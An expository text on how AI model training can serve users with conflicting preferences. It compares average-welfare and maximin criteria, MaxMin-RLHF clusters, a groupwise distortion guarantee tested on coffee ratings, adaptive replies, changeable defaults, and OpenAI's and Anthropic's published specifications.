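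Clusters learned from people's choices, which MaxMin-RLHF uses, fit the idea of a preference group better. However, people can make the same choices for different reasons. A user with dyslexia and a user in a hurry may both pick short replies and end up in one cluster, although a long reply is a much bigger problem for the user with dyslexia. The developer also chooses the number of clusters. If it looks for two groups when there are three, the smallest will probably end up inside one of the others, where its low score is hard to see. People also can't easily complain that an assistant neglects their cluster if they don't know which one they are in. A developer could sensibly train on clusters and then check the results by demographic group.

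If every user is a separate group, nobody's score gets lost in an average. But a win rate based on ten comparisons has a standard error of 16 points, so the lowest score among millions of users would mostly reflect chance. Shared problems would also be easy to miss. If 5% of users write in a language the assistant handles badly and score 3, while one other user scores 1 for a reason nobody else shares, maximin gives priority to that one user.

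### One policy with different replies

The conflict between groups has been so sharp partly because everyone received replies from the same mixture. A single policy can give different groups different replies, because the prompt can include the user's settings or notes from earlier conversations.

Brodkey and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user who want opposite replies, scoring 1 for the reply they want and 0 for the other. Any fixed mixture of the two replies averages 0.5, but a policy that matches its reply to each user's type can average 1. Adapting helps even if the assistant sometimes misjudges what a user wants. Suppose 60% of users like short replies, and the assistant identifies each user's preference correctly 90% of the time. Everyone then has an expected score of 0.9. The fixed policy with the highest average scores 0.6, and the maximin fixed policy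 gives both groups 0.5, so adapting is much better by either standard. The majority would still do slightly better if every reply were short, since they would score 1.

Some qualities don't need to be adapted to different users. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) used people's scores of replies on several qualities to count how often two qualities favoured different replies in the same pair. Helpfulness conflicted with correctness in 3% of pairs and with coherence in 7%, but with concision in 77%. They then trained a seven-billion-parameter model on helpfulness and one other quality at a time, at five different weightings. Helpfulness improved together with correctness, and with coherence, at every weighting, but no weighting improved both helpfulness and concision. A developer can therefore make replies more correct for everyone and adapt only matters such as length.

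On a second dataset, scored by GPT-4, the same measurements did not predict the effects of training. Conflict rates were below 20%, but training made the second quality worse at every weighting. Much of the decline came from long, repetitive replies that distorted the scores, so a developer should be wary of using AI ratings to decide which qualities conflict.

### Judging each group against its own best policy

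Brodkey and colleagues developed a training method for a policy that knows which groups each user belongs to. If the groups don't overlap, a developer can train a separate policy for each. But someone who is over 65, a parent and a coffee expert may belong to three groups, and can receive only one reply. Training a separate policy for every combination becomes impractical, because six overlapping groups allow up to 64 combinations and twenty allow more than a million.

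The method instead keeps one mixture of replies for each group, along with a weight. It works in rounds:

1. A user arrives, and the method blends the mixtures of all the groups that user belongs to, in proportions that depend on their weights.
2. The user compares two replies.
3. Each of those groups' mixtures shifts towards the reply the user preferred.
4. A group gains weight if its mixture looks better than the blend on this comparison, and loses weight if it looks worse.

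The final policy averages the blends from all the rounds. With enough comparisons, no fixed mixture within the KL limit would beat it in noticeably more than half of the comparisons for any group. The number of comparisons needed grows only slowly with the number of groups, but a group with 1% of users needs about ten times as many comparisons in total as one with 10%.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the result also limits each group's distortion, which here means the average satisfaction the group would get from its own best fixed mixture, divided by what it actually gets. Gölz and colleagues proved the same limit for the whole population. At κ = 2 the limit is 1.31, so every group gets at least 76% of what its own best fixed mixture would give it.

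Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They used the ratings to simulate one comparison per person for training, and measured the results on other people's ratings. There were six overlapping groups: all respondents, and groups based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. In a second study, a language model played people with different backgrounds and rated six explanations of why the sky is blue. The table shows the average distortion for the group with the worst result.

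| Policy | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Groupwise method | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Same method with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Each option equally often | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For coffee, the worst-served group got about 93% of its best fixed result with the groupwise method and 78% with Nash learning. Most of the gain came from knowing the groups, since the same method without that information did only slightly better than Nash learning. But serving the four coffees at random achieved 1.12. The two methods that ignored groups raised average satisfaction above this level while making several groups worse off. The groupwise method's advantage over random choice was much larger for the answers about the sky, where two of the six answers were wrong. Neither study trained a language model, so they test the principle but not how well it would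 work in an assistant.

Choosing a policy by this guarantee can give a different result from choosing by maximin. Suppose one group can get at most 4 under any policy, while another could get 9.

| Policy | Group with a best score of 4 | Group with a best score of 9 | Lowest score | Highest distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1.80 |
| T | 3.9 | 9 | 3.9 | 1.03 |

Maximin picks S, because its lowest score is a tenth of a point higher. Guaranteeing every group at least 90% of its own best score rules out S and allows T. Ramesh and colleagues' method of reducing the highest group loss has the same weakness as maximin here. As Brodkey and colleagues note, a group whose loss is below the highest can still be far from its own best result.

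The groupwise guarantee seems more attractive than maximin when the assistant can adapt, because it doesn't make one group worse off for a tiny improvement in another. The developer also doesn't have to decide which group is worst off. Like regret, though, the guarantee does little for people whom no available policy serves well. It also covers only groups the developer names in advance. If the developer names "parents" but not "parents who use a screen reader", the second group could do badly while parents as a whole do well.

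A developer may still end up using a worst-off rule even when users state exactly what they want. Lee and colleagues trained one model to follow priorities given in the prompt, such as 80% harmless and 20% helpful. Training mostly on balanced priorities worked for harmlessness and helpfulness, but for humour and helpfulness the resulting model failed to offer a good range of trade-offs. They therefore shifted training towards whichever priorities the model currently served worst. This gave the best range of trade-offs on most tasks and took about nine hours of computing on a graphics processor, less than half of what any alternative needed. Users with different priorities still compete for training effort, and a low score may only mean that their request is hard to satisfy.

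### Conflicts that adaptation leaves

An assistant can't adapt to people it knows nothing about. Suppose one conversation in five comes from such a user, and everyone else gets exactly the length they like. With the 60–40 split, always giving unknown users short replies yields 1 for the majority and 0.8 for the minority, an average of 0.92. Giving them an even mix yields 0.9 for both groups. The average criterion still selects short replies and maximin still selects the even mix, but the choice now changes the average by 0.02, compared with 0.1 when the assistant couldn't adapt at all.

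This assumes that unknown users are spread evenly across groups, which may not be true. People who turn off the assistant's memory to protect their privacy stay unknown however often they use the assistant, so they could become the worst-off group.

Sometimes several people have to share one reply, such as a meeting summary for a team or a worksheet for thirty pupils. If their preferences conflict, the developer still has to choose between serving them best on average, serving the worst-off reader best, or something in between, even when the assistant knows what each reader would prefer. Separate versions might work for the pupils, but a contract or a public notice has to be the same for everyone.

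Replies can also affect people who never use the assistant. A landlord may prefer to send a tenant a threatening letter rather than a polite one. Both criteria, as defined earlier, count only users, so adapting perfectly to the landlord would raise the scores and ignore the harm to the tenant. The assistant also should not adapt factual claims to users' preferences. If some users like hearing that a vaccine is dangerous, giving each group the claims it prefers would raise satisfaction in every group but mislead people about their health.

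An assistant should also limit what it infers about users. Guessing someone's religion or illness from past conversations may be intrusive even when the guess is right. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a group label can strongly affect a model's output and lead it to exaggerate differences that the people surveyed do not show. For many purposes a developer doesn't need such guesses because it can ask users what they want, such as how long replies should be.

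### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

Developers already rely on defaults and customisation. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a fairly small number of rules that nobody can override and a larger number of defaults that people can change. For example, the model should generally roast a user who asks for it, despite a default against abuse.

In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of these rules, organised around five values. The German news site KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed most of its detailed instructions about style so that style would depend more on users' preferences. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new part covers how the model should use conversations and memories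 to understand what people want.

The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that users can explicitly override some principles, while weaker guidelines can give way to what the context implies. The model should use a person's history without overgeneralising from it, letting it override the details of a request or revealing private information. OpenAI also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". KIberblick notes that OpenAI says its models do not yet fully follow these rules.

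Anthropic's similar document, *Claude's Constitution*, which the company calls the final authority on its vision for Claude, applies to the models it offers for general use. Some of its specialised models don't fully fit the document, so a developer can also serve different needs with different models. One of Anthropic's aims is for Claude to give its users real help. Like OpenAI's faithfulness to human intent, this aim concerns how the assistant should treat the people it is working for. It doesn't settle whether a large gain for one group justifies a small loss for another, so it implies neither the average criterion nor maximin.

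Defaults that users can change make the choice between the criteria less important. In the earlier 60–40 split, suppose anyone can get the length they like by asking, but having to ask lowers their score by 0.1 points. With a short default, the majority scores 1 and the minority 0.9. A thorough default reverses these scores. Maximin and leximin applied to groups rank the two defaults equally, and the average criterion favours the short one.

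The two groups may lose different amounts by having to ask, however. If people who like thorough replies are mostly new to the assistant and don't know they can ask, they might lose 0.4. A short default then gives them 0.6 and averages 0.84 over all users, while a thorough default gives the majority 0.9 and averages 0.94. Both criteria now favour the thorough default, although most users like short replies. With this split, the criteria disagree only when the minority's loss from having to ask is between 1 and 1.5 times the majority's. The range is much wider for a minority of 1%, but nobody loses more than they would by having to ask. A developer would often do better to make the setting easier to find than to argue about the default.

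Maximizing average welfare can also justify rules that nobody can override, although such rules look more like absolute priority. A nurse, a worried parent or someone who intends to harm themselves might ask for the largest safe dose of a painkiller. If the assistant can't tell them apart, its reply is in effect a rule for all of them. Suppose that out of every 1,000 senders, 999 would gain one unit of welfare from an exact answer and one would lose 5,000. Withholding the answer is then better on average as well as for the person at greatest risk. If that person would lose only 500, answering is better on average, but maximin still requires withholding. Readers therefore can't tell which criterion led to a ban on certain answers unless the developer also explains how many people's benefit it was willing to give up.
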